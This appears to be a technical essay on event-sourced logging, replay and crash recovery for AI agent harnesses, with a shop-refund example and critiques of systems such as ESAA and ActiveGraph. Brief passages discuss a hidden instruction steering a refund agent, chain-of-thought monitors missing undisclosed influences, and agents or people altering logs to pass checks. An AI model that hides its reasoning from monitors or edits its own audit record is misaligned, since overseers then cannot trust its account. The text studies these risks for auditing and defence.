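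Suppose the shop then discovers that the broken item cost only $14. Young describes two ways accountants correct an entry like this. In a partial reversal, they take back $26. In a full reversal, they take back $40 and enter a new refund of $14. Auditors find the full reversal easier to follow because both the cancelled amount and the intended one appear in the books. Either correction adds new events and leaves event 5 unchanged. The new events do not move any money, so the shop would still have to ask the customer for its $26 back. Gray calls actions such as dispensing cash "real", meaning that nobody can undo them, and a payment to an outside customer is much the same.

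### Order, causes and conflicting writes

Event-sourced programs rely on sequence numbers for order, because clocks on different machines disagree. In Young's basic design, the store is a table with one row per event. Each row holds the event's data, a version number and an identifier for the thing the event concerns. Events with the same identifier form a stream, and version numbers run in order only within a stream.

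The numbers also let the store reject conflicting writes. Say a customer complains by email and by chat, and two copies of the support agent take up order 1042 at once. Both read the stream when its last event is number 2, then propose a refund. Each write includes the number of the last event the writer read. The store accepts the first proposal as event 3. When the second arrives with the number 2, the store returns an error because the last event is now number 3. The second harness then rereads the stream, finds the pending refund and drops its own. The store has to check the number and write the event in a single transaction, or both copies could pass the check before either write is saved.

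The protection depends on what the stream covers. If the shop kept one stream per agent run, the two proposals would go into different streams, neither write would conflict and the customer could receive $80. Agent toolkits often organise their logs by conversation. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, for example, describes a toolkit that keeps its event log in the conversation's state and uses a lock to order updates to that state. That arrangement suits a coding agent with its own working copy of the files, but a refund agent shares its orders and payment account with other runs.

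Ordering events across streams requires a second sequence number that covers the whole store. That number gives the order in which the store received the events, which may differ from the order in which things happened outside it.

The log needs a separate field for causes, because the order of events shows only which came first. If Okafor approved two $40 refunds in the same minute and the harness paid both shortly afterwards, the order would not show which approval belonged to which payment, but the `caused_by` pointers would. ActiveGraph, the system described in *The Log is the Agent*, stores such a pointer and an actor with each event, so a reader can trace a claim in a finished report back to the model call that produced it. A pointer identifies the event that triggered a piece of code but not what authorized the action, so event 4 also carries a grant number.

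### Projections and snapshots

The four-part state in the table is one projection, a view that the program can recompute from the events. Other functions over the same log would give other views, such as total refunds per day or the refunds each employee approved. Event 7 did not change the order's state, but a projection that lists unfinished runs would need it.

Teams can also use projections to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the program ran. Young imagines an online retailer that wants to know whether people who remove an item from their basket tend to buy it later. A team that stores only the current basket has to start collecting data and wait, but one that has stored every addition and removal can write a new projection, run it from the first event and report on years of past behaviour. Similarly, the shop's accountant could find out how many refunds employees had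 approved within five seconds of the proposal, because the events contain both times. Such quick approvals might suggest that employees were not reading the proposals. The events would not show whether an employee had opened the customer's photographs unless somebody had decided in advance to record that.

Most programs update their projections a moment after writing the events. A slightly old figure does no harm in a daily report, but it could lead the harness to pay a refund twice. The payment step therefore computes its state from the order's own stream, with the version check as a second safeguard.

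Long streams take time to fold. Young's example is the order book for a heavily traded share, which might collect five million events in a day. Programs therefore save snapshots, which are stored copies of some S_k. To get S_n, the program loads S_k and applies only events k+1 to n. Snapshots belong in a separate table, because a program trying to write one into a busy stream would keep colliding with new events. A snapshot taken at event 4 stays correct however many events follow, as long as f stays the same.

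Snapshots carry a risk for auditors. Once a snapshot exists, the program can run without the older events, so someone short of storage may delete them. The snapshot would still hold the balance, but nobody could trace the events that produced it.

### The deletion test

Many programs write an append-only file of events without being event-sourced, and the file may look just like an event log. A practical test is to stop the program, back up the store that holds its current state, and delete the original along with any snapshots. The tester then runs f over the log and checks whether the result matches the backup. Fowler calls the ability to recreate state from the log a complete rebuild, and Young describes derived state as data that one is "willing to delete".

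The plain log line from the refund example ("refund issued order=1042 amount=40.00 status=ok") would fail the test. The shop could use it to recompute its total refunds, but not to find out which refunds were waiting for approval or who had approved the others. A mismatch points to a place where the program changes its state without writing an event. Developers can run the test every night on a copy of the data.

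The test can give different answers for different parts of one program. The OpenHands toolkit keeps its record of the agent's interactions in the event log, but it stores some fields outside the log, including the agent's status and its confirmation policy, which governs when the agent must ask a person first. The software can update those fields without going through the log. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent needed approval on a given day would depend on the developers having also logged changes to that policy as events.

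A pass shows only that the log is sufficient to produce the program's own state. If the shop's agent paid a refund without updating either the log or the state, the two would still match.

### ESAA, an event-sourced system for coding agents

*ESAA* (Event Sourcing for Autonomous Agents; dos Santos Filho, 2026) applies the pattern to agents that write software. The agents have no permission to change files. They may return only a result, which can contain proposed file changes, or an issue report, which describes a defect. An ordinary program called the orchestrator does the rest.

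Both kinds of message follow a fixed format. The agent must identify the task, the attempt and itself, and must include an idempotency key, a label by which the orchestrator can recognise a message that it has already handled. A proposed change consists of a file path and a patch. The orchestrator then works through six steps:

1. It checks the message against the format and against a contract that lists what this type of task allows.
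2. If the message breaks a rule, it issues a rejection event.
3. If the message passes, it writes the proposed changes to the project's files.
4. It appends events to the log.
5. It recomputes the roadmap, a file that lists every task with its status, its dependencies and the names of its files.
6. It replays the log and checks the result against a fingerprint stored in the roadmap.

The agents never read the raw log. The orchestrator prepares a shorter view for each task, which keeps the agent's input small. A finished task can never reopen. If someone later finds a defect, an issue report can create a new repair task, much as an accountant corrects an error by adding a new entry.

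The rejection event fills the gap that textbook event sourcing leaves. The order of steps 3 and 4 is harder to defend. The paper calls its design "trace-first" and says the system records an event before any irreversible effect, but in the pipeline the orchestrator writes the files first. A crash after the write but before the system records the event would leave a changed file with no event to explain it.

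The check in step 6 rebuilds the task list from the log, puts it into a standard form so that equal states always produce identical text, and computes a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. In the pseudocode, the program compares this hash with the one saved in the roadmap file, but never hashes the task list saved next to it. Someone could therefore mark an unfinished task as done in the roadmap, leave the saved hash alone and pass the check. Hashing the saved list as well would fix this.

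The format also allows patches to the event log, because it accepts any path that begins with `src/` or `.roadmap/` and the log is a file in `.roadmap/`. The contracts would have to forbid an agent from proposing a patch to its own log.

### What the two case studies can show

The first case study was a landing page, with 9 tasks done one after another and 49 events. It used GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3 Pro. Each task went through a cycle of five events, from opening an attempt to updating the task. Nine cycles plus four events for starting, checking and ending the run would account for all 49, which suggests that nothing had to be retried. The paper says that it used these tools to simulate the orchestrator's behaviour, and it lists an official command-line program as future work. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can keep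 to the message format than that a finished orchestrator can enforce it.

The second was a clinical dashboard with live audio transcription, planned as 50 tasks in 15 phases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5 took ten tasks each, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 took five each. Over about 15 hours, the four agents produced 86 events: 30 task claims, 30 task completions, 17 promotions of tasks from the backlog, 8 phase completions and one event that set up the roadmap.

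According to the paper's abstract, both projects ended in success, but at the time of analysis the second had finished only 31 of its 50 tasks and 8 of its 15 phases. There were also only 30 completion events for the 31 finished tasks. The set-up event may have loaded one task as already finished, but the paper does not explain the difference. An auditor would need to know the cause, because an event-sourced system should make it impossible for a task to be finished without a completion event.

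In this second study the log had 5 event types, down from 15. Dos Santos Filho argues that the orchestrator's file writes no longer need events, since a reader can infer them from a claim followed by a completion. A reader can infer that an agent probably wrote something, but not what it wrote. For example, one entry shows Opus 4.6 completing a security task with the note "Rules documented: true", but doesn't include the rules. Under the deletion test, the log could therefore restore the roadmap but not the source code, which the team would have to recover from a version control system such as Git.

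The reports of zero rejections don't show that an invalid message would be caught and logged. In the first study, no agent broke the format, so the orchestrator's ability to catch a violation wasn't tested. In the second, none of the five event types represents a rejection, so a rejected message would have had no obvious place in the log.

The evidence for concurrent work comes mainly from a single minute in which Gemini finished one task while Opus claimed five others within five seconds. The log recorded these events in order. But the paper leaves detecting and resolving conflicting file changes to future work, and that is the hard part of having several agents in one project.

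Neither study has a comparison system. The paper's feature table credits ESAA with all nine features and AutoGen, MetaGPT, LangGraph and CrewAI with far fewer, but Dos Santos Filho did not run those systems on the same projects. The studies therefore can't show whether event sourcing made the agents' work better, cheaper or easier to audit. Dos Santos Filho accepts that they demonstrate technical feasibility, not better performance. A better test would give the same tasks to an agent with ordinary logs and Git, plant known faults in both projects, and count how many an outside auditor could trace from each record.

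### What has to pass through the log

ESAA aims for complete mediation by letting agents propose changes but not make them. If an agent also had an open shell (a command line on the machine), it could edit a file or call the payment service directly, and the orchestrator would have no event to append.

Logging the shell commands helps only a little. An entry might show that the agent ran `python fix.py` and what the program printed. The script could have changed forty files and contacted three servers, and the entry would look the same. To cover those effects, the developers would need to keep the shell from reaching anything important, or record file and network activity at a lower level. They can also compare the files on disk with the files expected from the log. ESAA's own check would miss a stray edit because it covers the task list, not the contents of the files.

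Many popular coding agents do not allow this kind of control. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a companion system for commercial products such as Claude Code, Codex and Grok, instead creates events from what the agents have already done. A small program reads each product's own log, or is triggered by a hook in the product, and converts what it finds into events. In the worst case, it has to keep checking some visible part of the product for changes. The system's own summaries, such as its task list and its handoff notes for the next agent, pass the deletion test because it can rebuild them from its events. But the agents' actions do not depend on those events. The agents would keep working if the converter stopped, so the system's record of their actions has the same weakness as any logging added afterwards.

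Completeness also depends on what each event contains. Event 3 in the refund example has the proposed amount, which is all that f needs, but not the text the model received before proposing it. If the accountant suspects that a hidden instruction in the customer's message steered the agent, replaying all seven events will produce the right order status but won't show whether that happened. A fingerprint of the input isn't enough, because it can confirm that a stored text is the right one but can't recreate a missing text. The harness has to store the input itself, or every piece of it and the exact rule for assembling them.

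The same applies to information from outside. In Fowler's example, a program asks for an exchange rate on December 5 and replays the event on December 20, when the rate has changed. To fix this, the gateway saves each answer and returns the saved one during replay. The shop's harness does this when it writes the $40 price into event 2. The harness needs to save and reuse model outputs too, because the model may answer differently if asked again.

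### The costs and their remedies

Event formats change over time. If the shop starts recording a reason with each refund, its older events will not have one. The simplest remedy is a tolerant reader, which accepts both formats and reports missing reasons as "not recorded". It should not fill in a guess, because an auditor could mistake it for evidence. For larger changes, programmers write an upcaster, a function that converts old events to the new format as the program reads them, without changing the stored events. As upcasters accumulate, they can slow the program down, and a team may then copy the entire log into the new format. The team can use the copy for daily work as long as it keeps the original for auditors.

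Changes to f are harder to notice. Fowler counts it as an advantage that a programmer can fix a bug, reprocess the events and get the state that the program should have had. But an auditor may need the incorrect state that the program had at the time. Suppose a bug in November hid earlier refunds from the approval screen, so Okafor saw a total of $0 and approved a second refund. A rebuild after the fix would show that $40 had already been refunded by then, and Okafor would look careless. The shop should keep the old versions of f and record with each event which version was running.

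Log growth is a greater problem for agents than for the systems Young had in mind, whose events are small. In 2014 Young advised that a company whose data would fit on a microSD card need not worry about deleting any of it. ESAA's 86 events took up about 15 kilobytes, but only because they left out the files and the model's inputs. Those inputs add up quickly because each one normally repeats the one before. If each of 200 model calls adds 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the final input has 400,000 tokens. Storing every input in full would take 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 40 million tokens. Storing each new piece once, and recording each input as a list of pieces, would take about 400,000 tokens plus the lists.

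Rebuilding is fast for one run but can be slow for a company's entire history. The OpenHands developers measured less than a millisecond to save an event and less than 20 milliseconds to recover after a crash, both negligible next to the time a model takes to respond. Young estimates that building a new projection over a company's entire history might take a weekend. Snapshots shorten routine rebuilds, and a team can keep an old projection in service until its replacement has caught up.

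The last drawback is unfamiliarity. Most programmers learn to store the current state and overwrite it, and Fowler writes that many find it awkward to package every change as an event. They also have to get used to screens that lag slightly behind the log. Young acknowledges that modelling every action costs more, and expects the extra expense to be worthwhile only in the parts of a business that matter most. The shop could use event sourcing for refunds and approvals and an ordinary database for its product descriptions. However, Fowler warns that some of the more advanced uses, such as correcting a past event and recomputing everything that followed, are very hard to add to a system that was not event-sourced from the start.

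## What can a replay show when a model's answers vary?

Rerunning the support agent on the customer's old message to see whether it proposes $40 would give the shop's accountant poor evidence about November. By February the order database lists order 1042 as refunded, so the agent would probably decline. Even with a copy of the November database, the model might write something different. Unless someone had disconnected the payment service, the test could also pay the customer twice.

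*Replay* can mean either this kind of test or rebuilding the original run from stored records. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for keeping evidence of agent runs, calls the test *re-execution* and the rebuilding *forensic reconstruction*. In event sourcing, *replay* means reconstruction, so a new run with a live model is better called a *rerun*.

### How much a model's answers vary

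A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software then chooses one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always chooses the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

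The variation comes from rounding. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so the totals depend slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from different text. Even if the shop logged every setting it controls, it would not know how busy its provider's servers were.

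Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the modified version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, another program for running models. A company that runs its own model can get repeatable answers if it accepts slower ones, but a company that rents access depends on what the provider offers.

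Small differences matter more for agents, because each output becomes part of the next input. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on 500 software repair tasks, ten times in each of twelve set-ups, for a total of 60,000 runs. With one model, DeepSWE-preview, pairs of runs typically diverged at token 5 under the usual temperature and at token 56 under temperature 0. In one temperature 0 pair, working on the web framework Django, both agents wrote the same first 93 tokens. Then one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first agent searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

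Some newer models don't allow users to set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list it among the settings that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reports how often a rerun produces the same action, rather than guaranteeing an exact match.

### Serving answers from the record

A replay avoids the problem by reusing saved answers, as Fowler's gateway did with the exchange rate. The harness needs to do the following:

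1. Before each model call, it puts the full request into a standard form and computes a hash of it. The request includes the instructions, the messages, the list of tools and the name of the model.
2. It sends the request and stores the response in the log under that hash.
3. It does the same for each tool call, using the tool's name and arguments.
4. During a replay, the harness's ordinary code runs again. Each time it is about to make a call, it computes the hash and looks for it in the log.
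5. If it finds the hash, it uses the stored response and contacts nobody.

If the hash is missing, the code is making a call that it did not make in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a replay needs an explicit rule for such calls. For example, the replay could stop, or it could make a live call and mark the answer as new.

The hash has to cover the full request. If it covered only the customer's message, a replay after someone had rewritten the refund instructions would return the answer recorded under the old instructions.

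A hash of a call's tool name and arguments is not always enough to identify its recorded result. If an agent looks up order 1042 before and after a refund, both calls have the same hash but can return different results. For this reason, the replay guarantee in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) depends on checking each call's position in the sequence as well as its content.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that replays each tool's recorded answers in order, so the third call to a tool gets that tool's third recorded answer. An extra or missing call stops the replay, but calls to two different tools could swap places without causing an error. Developers also have to mark every call that Chronicle should record. An unmarked call goes to the live service during a replay, so an unmarked call to a payment service could make the payment again. In Chawla and Koul's tests, recording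 added about 23 microseconds per call, while a small model on a laptop took about three seconds to answer.

### ActiveGraph's rules and its two kinds of replay

ActiveGraph, the system in *The Log is the Agent*, is a detailed example of this approach. Yohei Nakajima built it and published the paper in May 2026. An ActiveGraph program consists of behaviors, pieces of code that react to new events by adding further events. The system computes its state from the log with a fold, as the refund example did. Behaviors have to be as predictable as the function f in that example, so Nakajima sets rules for the code:

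- A behavior may not read the clock, draw random numbers or create its own identifiers. It takes the time from the event and gets identifiers from ActiveGraph.
- It may contact the outside world only through ActiveGraph's own functions for model and tool calls, which record the responses.
- It may not depend on shared data that can change from one use to the next.

Nakajima exempts live model calls from these rules, because during a replay the recorded response takes the model's place.

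Programmers can still break the rules. Suppose a behavior allows refunds only within 30 days of purchase and gets today's date from the computer's clock. It would approve a refund in November but refuse the same refund in a February replay, and the mismatch would reveal the mistake. The behavior should have compared the purchase date with the time stored in the event.

ActiveGraph finds such mistakes through strict replay. It runs every behavior again, compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference with an error identifying that event. Nakajima says a clean strict replay proves that the run is reproducible, which is a little too strong, because the 30-day behavior would pass if somebody ran the replay the next morning. A tester could expose the fault sooner by setting the computer's clock forward.

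Permissive replay, the default when someone loads a run, skips that comparison. If a developer has edited a prompt since the original run, the request's hash no longer matches, so ActiveGraph calls the live model and adds its answer as a new event. Active Graph's project page describes this mode more narrowly, as rebuilding the state without running the behaviors. An auditor should ask for a strict replay, because a permissive replay could mix answers from November with answers from February.

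Nakajima demonstrates the system on an investment research task covering three companies. The program writes research questions, searches documents, extracts claims with supporting evidence and produces a memo on each company. The run produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. All the responses were recorded answers that ship with the software. Nakajima ran it twice and got identical logs, which shows that replay works on this example but not how the system works with a live model. The paper reports no measured gain in task performance, as Nakajima acknowledges, and its only tests are Nakajima's own.

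Nakajima also notes that ActiveGraph has no checkpoints, so it has to replay a million-event log from the beginning. The paper leaves open how to order events when several agents write to the same graph.

One log entry in the paper records a call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0. In September 2026, Anthropic scheduled that model's retirement from its API (the service through which programs use its models) for November 30. Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun calls to it, but anyone with the log can still replay the stored answer.

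### Branching from a recorded run

Recorded responses also let developers test what would have happened if something had been different, without repeating the whole run. ActiveGraph can copy a run up to a chosen event, change something there and continue from that point. If a developer changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the system takes the first 149 steps from the record and runs only the steps from 150 on. It then lists the differences between the two final states. The original run stays unchanged.

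The saving in input tokens is smaller than the saving in steps. Steps 150 to 200 are about a quarter of the run, but they contain about 44% of the input tokens if each input repeats the previous one and adds a fixed number of tokens.

An investigator could use branching to test whether a hidden instruction in the customer's message led the agent to propose the refund. They would delete the instruction and run the agent again from its first model call, with a dummy payment service in place of the real one. A single branch would prove little, because the agent might have acted differently even with the instruction. The investigator would need perhaps twenty runs with the instruction and twenty without it. If the agent proposed a refund in nineteen of the first group and three of the second, the instruction would be the likely cause.

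Providers can limit this method. For some models, the provider returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the harness sends it back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the API now returns an error if a user has edited the conversation that came before a piece of reasoning. Anthropic made the change to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train other models. In the refund example, the investigator could not both edit the customer's message and keep the model's reasoning from the order lookup. Dropping that reasoning avoids the error but leaves the model with less information than it had in November. On these models, only the original account or a linked one can use the encrypted reasoning, which is a further obstacle for an outside investigator.

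Chronicle uses partial replay to test repairs. In one of its six test cases, a shop's agent takes the refund amount from the order number, so it might try to refund $1,042 on a $40 order. The test sends the model's recorded request to a new version of the refund tool that has a spending cap, and checks that the tool refuses. Replaying everything from the record would not test the repair because the new code would never run. In all six cases, the old code failed the test and the repaired code passed.

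Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests caught 51. None of the other changes let the original unsafe action through, but 110 were undetectable with these recordings, mostly because each recording contains only one input. A recorded incident can therefore show that a cap would have stopped this refund, but the shop would need other tests to check how the cap handles other refunds. The evidence is also limited because the models were simulated, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together.

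### The same method in crash recovery

Software companies also use recorded responses to recover from crashes, a technique they call durable execution. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* shows this with a program that handles a pizza order. The program calls outside services through functions called activities, and Temporal stores each result in an event history. If the machine crashes, another one runs the program again from the first line. When the program reaches an activity that has already finished, it gets the stored result instead of running the activity again. At the end of the history, the program starts making real calls. Mistral, a French AI company, uses the same approach in its workflow product.

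Temporal checks the program much as strict replay does. In another example from the walkthrough, a reporting program waits four hours if a random number is 50 or more. On the first run, the number is 84 and the program waits. On replay it is 14, so the program tries to skip the wait, and Temporal stops because the next command doesn't match the history. Temporal counts language model calls among the operations that can vary this way, so developers should put them in activities.

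A shop that ran its support agent on such a system would already have much of the record its accountant needs, though how much depends on how the developers divided the agent's work into activities. The history records each activity's input and output. If the whole agent, with all its model calls, ran as one activity, the history would show only the customer's complaint and the agent's closing message. That might be enough to recover from a crash, but it would not explain why the agent issued a refund.

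### What a clean replay proves

A clean strict replay shows that this code, given these recorded responses, produces this sequence of events and this final state. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes this as internal consistency under the recorded context and makes no claim about the outside world.

Internal consistency helps an auditor detect some tampering. If someone changed the amount in event 3 from $40 to $14 but not the model's stored response, the replay would stop at event 3. Someone who changed both, along with everything that followed from them, could compute new hashes and pass the replay, because computing a hash requires no secret.

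A replay also cannot detect a record that was false from the start. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the harness inserted a sentence that the model never produced. A replay would return that sentence as if the model had written it.

A replay also doesn't show how the model would usually respond. If the model proposed $40 in 90 of 100 reruns and $400 in the other ten, a replay of the November run would still show the recorded $40 every time. The accountant only needs to know what happened in November, but whoever decides whether to keep the agent should also know about the $400 proposals.

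### Written reasoning as evidence of why

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit what influenced the answer, so it may not explain what the agent did. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested seven reasoning models with details that should have been irrelevant. In one set of tasks, the models made everyday choices, such as which flight to book, first without the detail and then with it. For example, the detail might be a passing remark that one airline had faced criticism over its labor practices. When a model switched its choice, Duzan and Stickland gave its written reasoning to a second model and told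 it exactly what to look for. The second model found signs of the detail's influence in only 16% of these cases. This fell to 5% when they added an instruction of the kind a developer might use to keep a model on topic, though the detail still changed the choices.

Detection was better when the model needed its reasoning to reach the answer. In a version where the model had to connect several facts to see why the detail mattered, the detection rate rose from 12% to 51%. On open-ended coding tasks, the second model found the influence nearly every time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work consistent with this, along with evidence that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning after they have settled on an answer. The support agent's reasoning is therefore probably better evidence of how it added up a refund for five items than of why it believed the customer.

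These experiments are limited evidence about current agents, because the seven models are older than the strongest ones now available and the researchers could see only summaries of the three Claude models' reasoning. But they could tell that the reasoning had left something out because they had run the same tasks with and without the detail. The shop could make the same comparison by branching. Replaying the reasoning would not help, because it would return the same text each time.

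The log may not contain the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's API never returns a Claude model's raw reasoning, though developers can request a summary written by a different model. On the newest models, the API by default returns an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning that the developer can't read. A harness that logged every response would then have no summaries, so a team that wants them has to turn them on before the agent runs.

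## What happens if an action succeeds but its record does not?

A replay can return only the responses that were logged. Suppose the payment service sends the customer $40, but the machine running the harness loses power before the harness appends event 5, RefundPaid. The log then ends with Okafor's approval, and replaying it produces an order with the refund still unpaid.

Paying and recording are separate operations on separate systems, so a program can crash between them. Programmers call this the dual-write problem. *Online Event Processing* (Kleppmann, Beresford and Svingen, 2019) describes it in a program that saves each record to a database and a search index. If the program fails between the two writes, the database and the index no longer match. Within one database, a transaction prevents this by making either all of a group of changes or none of them. Some transactions can span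 products from different vendors, but many storage systems don't support these and others run them slowly. A shop is even less likely to get another company's payment service to join a transaction with its log.

### Paying first or logging first

If the harness pays a refund and crashes before recording it, the log has no record of the payment. After a restart, the harness computes the order's state, finds an approved refund with no recorded payment, and pays it again. The customer now has $80, but the log shows only one $40 refund. The accountant could find the other only on the payment service's statement. ESAA has the same gap between acting and recording, though dos Santos Filho's orchestrator could at least inspect its own disk after a restart.

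If the harness logs a refund before issuing it, a crash between the two steps leaves a record of a refund that never happened. The state computed from the log is "paid", so the restarted harness emails the customer that the money is on its way. Nothing in the log looks wrong, and the shop will probably learn of the mistake when the customer complains.

The damage from a repeated refund depends on the payment service. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) simulates a billing service on which repeating a refund has no further effect. A real service might refuse to return more than the customer paid. That would stop a second $40 refund on a $40 order, but not a second $14 refund for one broken item from that order.

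### Recording the intent before the action

The usual remedy is to write one event before the action and another after it:

1. The harness appends an intent event, RefundStarted. It contains the exact request that the harness is about to send and an idempotency key, which here lets the payment service recognise a repeated request.
2. The harness sends the request with the key.
3. The harness appends an outcome event with the service's reply.

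In the log for order 1042, RefundStarted takes position 5 and RefundPaid moves to 6:

```
{"stream": "order-1042", "seq": 5, "type": "RefundStarted",
 "run": "r-88", "caused_by": 4,
 "data": {"amount": "40.00", "currency": "USD", "key": "order-1042-approval-4"}}
{"stream": "order-1042", "seq": 6, "type": "RefundPaid",
 "run": "r-88", "caused_by": 5,
 "data": {"amount": "40.00", "payment_ref": "rf-5520"}}
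```

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the payment company's API handles repeated requests. Version 1 of the API saves its response to the first request with a given key. If the key arrives again, the API returns the saved response without repeating the operation. It returns an error if the two requests differ, so the intent event has to hold the whole request.

| When the harness crashes | What the log holds | Has the money moved? | What the restarted harness does |
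|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing the intent | Approval only | No | Starts the refund normally |
| After the intent, before sending | Open intent | No | Sends the request with the stored key, and the service pays |
| While the service is working | Open intent | Not yet | Sends the same request, learns that the first is still running, and waits |
| After payment, before writing the outcome | Open intent | Yes | Sends the same request, receives the saved reply and records it |
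| After writing the outcome | Intent and outcome | Yes | Goes on to the email |

The worst result is an open intent, meaning an intent with no recorded outcome. An accountant who finds one knows that the shop attempted the refund and that somebody has to find out whether it went through.

The intent must be on disk before the agent sends the request, since a crash would erase an intent held only in memory. The function f should treat an open intent as a separate status, "in progress", so that another copy of the support agent neither pays the refund nor reports it as paid. If two copies try to start the refund at once, the version check allows only one intent into the stream.

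The harness should create the key. If the key were only the order number, a legitimate second refund on order 1042 would return an error or the reply to the first refund. A key built from the approval event, as above, allows one payment per approval.

*L3M* (2026) describes an agent harness that applies a similar idea throughout. It uses the log to determine its next step, such as a model call, and stores that step before starting it. If the program is killed, the next pass repairs the interruption. For a payment, however, restarting the work is safe only if the new request carries the original key.

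The service has a dual-write problem of its own, because it must both record the key and perform the action. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) puts both in one database transaction. A duplicate request that arrives while the original is running waits for it to finish. If the original succeeds, the duplicate gets the original's receipt. If the original fails, its key is removed too, and the duplicate can go ahead. The shop cannot do this, because its log and the customer's money are in different databases.

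### Settling an open intent

Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to retry with the same idempotency key only within 24 hours of the original request, because Stripe may delete the key after that and treat a repeated request as new. (Version 2 of the API allows 30 days.) If the shop's harness crashes on Friday evening and restarts on Monday, resending the request could refund the customer twice. The harness should instead look up the refund, which it can find if the shop included its own identifier in the original request.

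Even a prompt retry may not show whether the refund went through. Version 1 also saves server errors, so a request that failed with error 500 returns the same error when the harness repeats it, even if the money moved. Stripe advises treating the outcome of a 500 as unknown, checking its records and, if those don't resolve it, contacting support before repeating the operation. A harness can therefore write a false entry, even if nothing crashes, when it logs every timeout or 500 as "refund failed" instead of "outcome unknown".

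Looking up the refund has a weakness too. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that an empty result is consistent with a call that failed, a call that is still running and a call that finished but is not yet visible. Li proves that checking cannot be enough for a service without keys, unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in transit. The argument compares two situations:

- In one, the network loses the request and nothing happens.
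- In the other, the request takes effect after a delay δ.

The agent sees a timeout followed by empty lookups both when the network has lost the request and when the request is only late. To finish the task when the request is lost, the agent must resend it at some point, say within time T. Let δ be the delay of a late request, and let λ be the time before a completed action shows up in a lookup. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent has seen the same things in both cases when it resends. It therefore also resends when the original is late, and the customer gets two refunds.

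Waiting before the lookup works if delays are short and known. When Li's simulated requests always took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes produced exactly one action in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. With keys on every write and software that attached them automatically, the figure was 94%, and runs averaged a minute and a half.

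Some open intents will stay open. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, note that a client's own journal cannot supply duplicate detection that the provider lacks. They tested four recovery strategies on 37 simulated cases. Even with a list of everything that might have happened, each strategy could certify that the task was safely complete in only 28 cases. When completion can't be certified, the log should show the uncertainty and a person should take over.

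The refund example ends with an email, and mail services often don't accept a key. The one in Li's simulation doesn't, and its Sent folder updates two minutes late. After a crash, the shop has to risk sending either a second email or none. A second apology does little harm, so the harness can resend it. For a bank transfer without a key, it would be better to leave the intent open until someone had checked.

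### What event sourcing removes

A conventional program that stores its current state and also writes a log has an internal dual write. If it crashes between the two writes, an order can be marked "refunded" with no log entry, or the reverse. Event sourcing prevents this because the program derives its state from the log. arc42's *Transactional Outbox*, a page on a software architecture site, describes event sourcing as eliminating the dual write entirely but requiring a new way of storing data.

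"Entirely" is true of the program's own data, but the payment service keeps its records elsewhere. Kleppmann and colleagues make this point about stream processors, which are programs that handle events from a log as they arrive. Some guarantee that each event takes effect exactly once, but the guarantee does not hold when they write to an outside system. In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima acknowledges that ActiveGraph has a similar limit. A tool still changes the outside world the first time it runs, and only the record of that change can be replayed.

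### The transactional outbox

A shop that wants to keep its ordinary database can use a transactional outbox, a pattern described in Richardson's *Pattern: Transactional outbox*. In a single transaction, the program marks order 1042 as "refund due" and adds a row containing the request and its key to an outbox table. The database saves both changes or neither, and the row serves as the intent event. A separate program, the relay, reads the table, sends each request and marks its row as sent.

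If the relay crashes after sending a request but before marking the row, it will send the request again, so the receiver still has to recognise duplicates. Richardson also warns that a developer may forget to add the outbox row. For an audit log, this is less harmful than forgetting a log line, because a customer will complain about a refund that never goes out, but nobody notices when a refund goes out unlogged.

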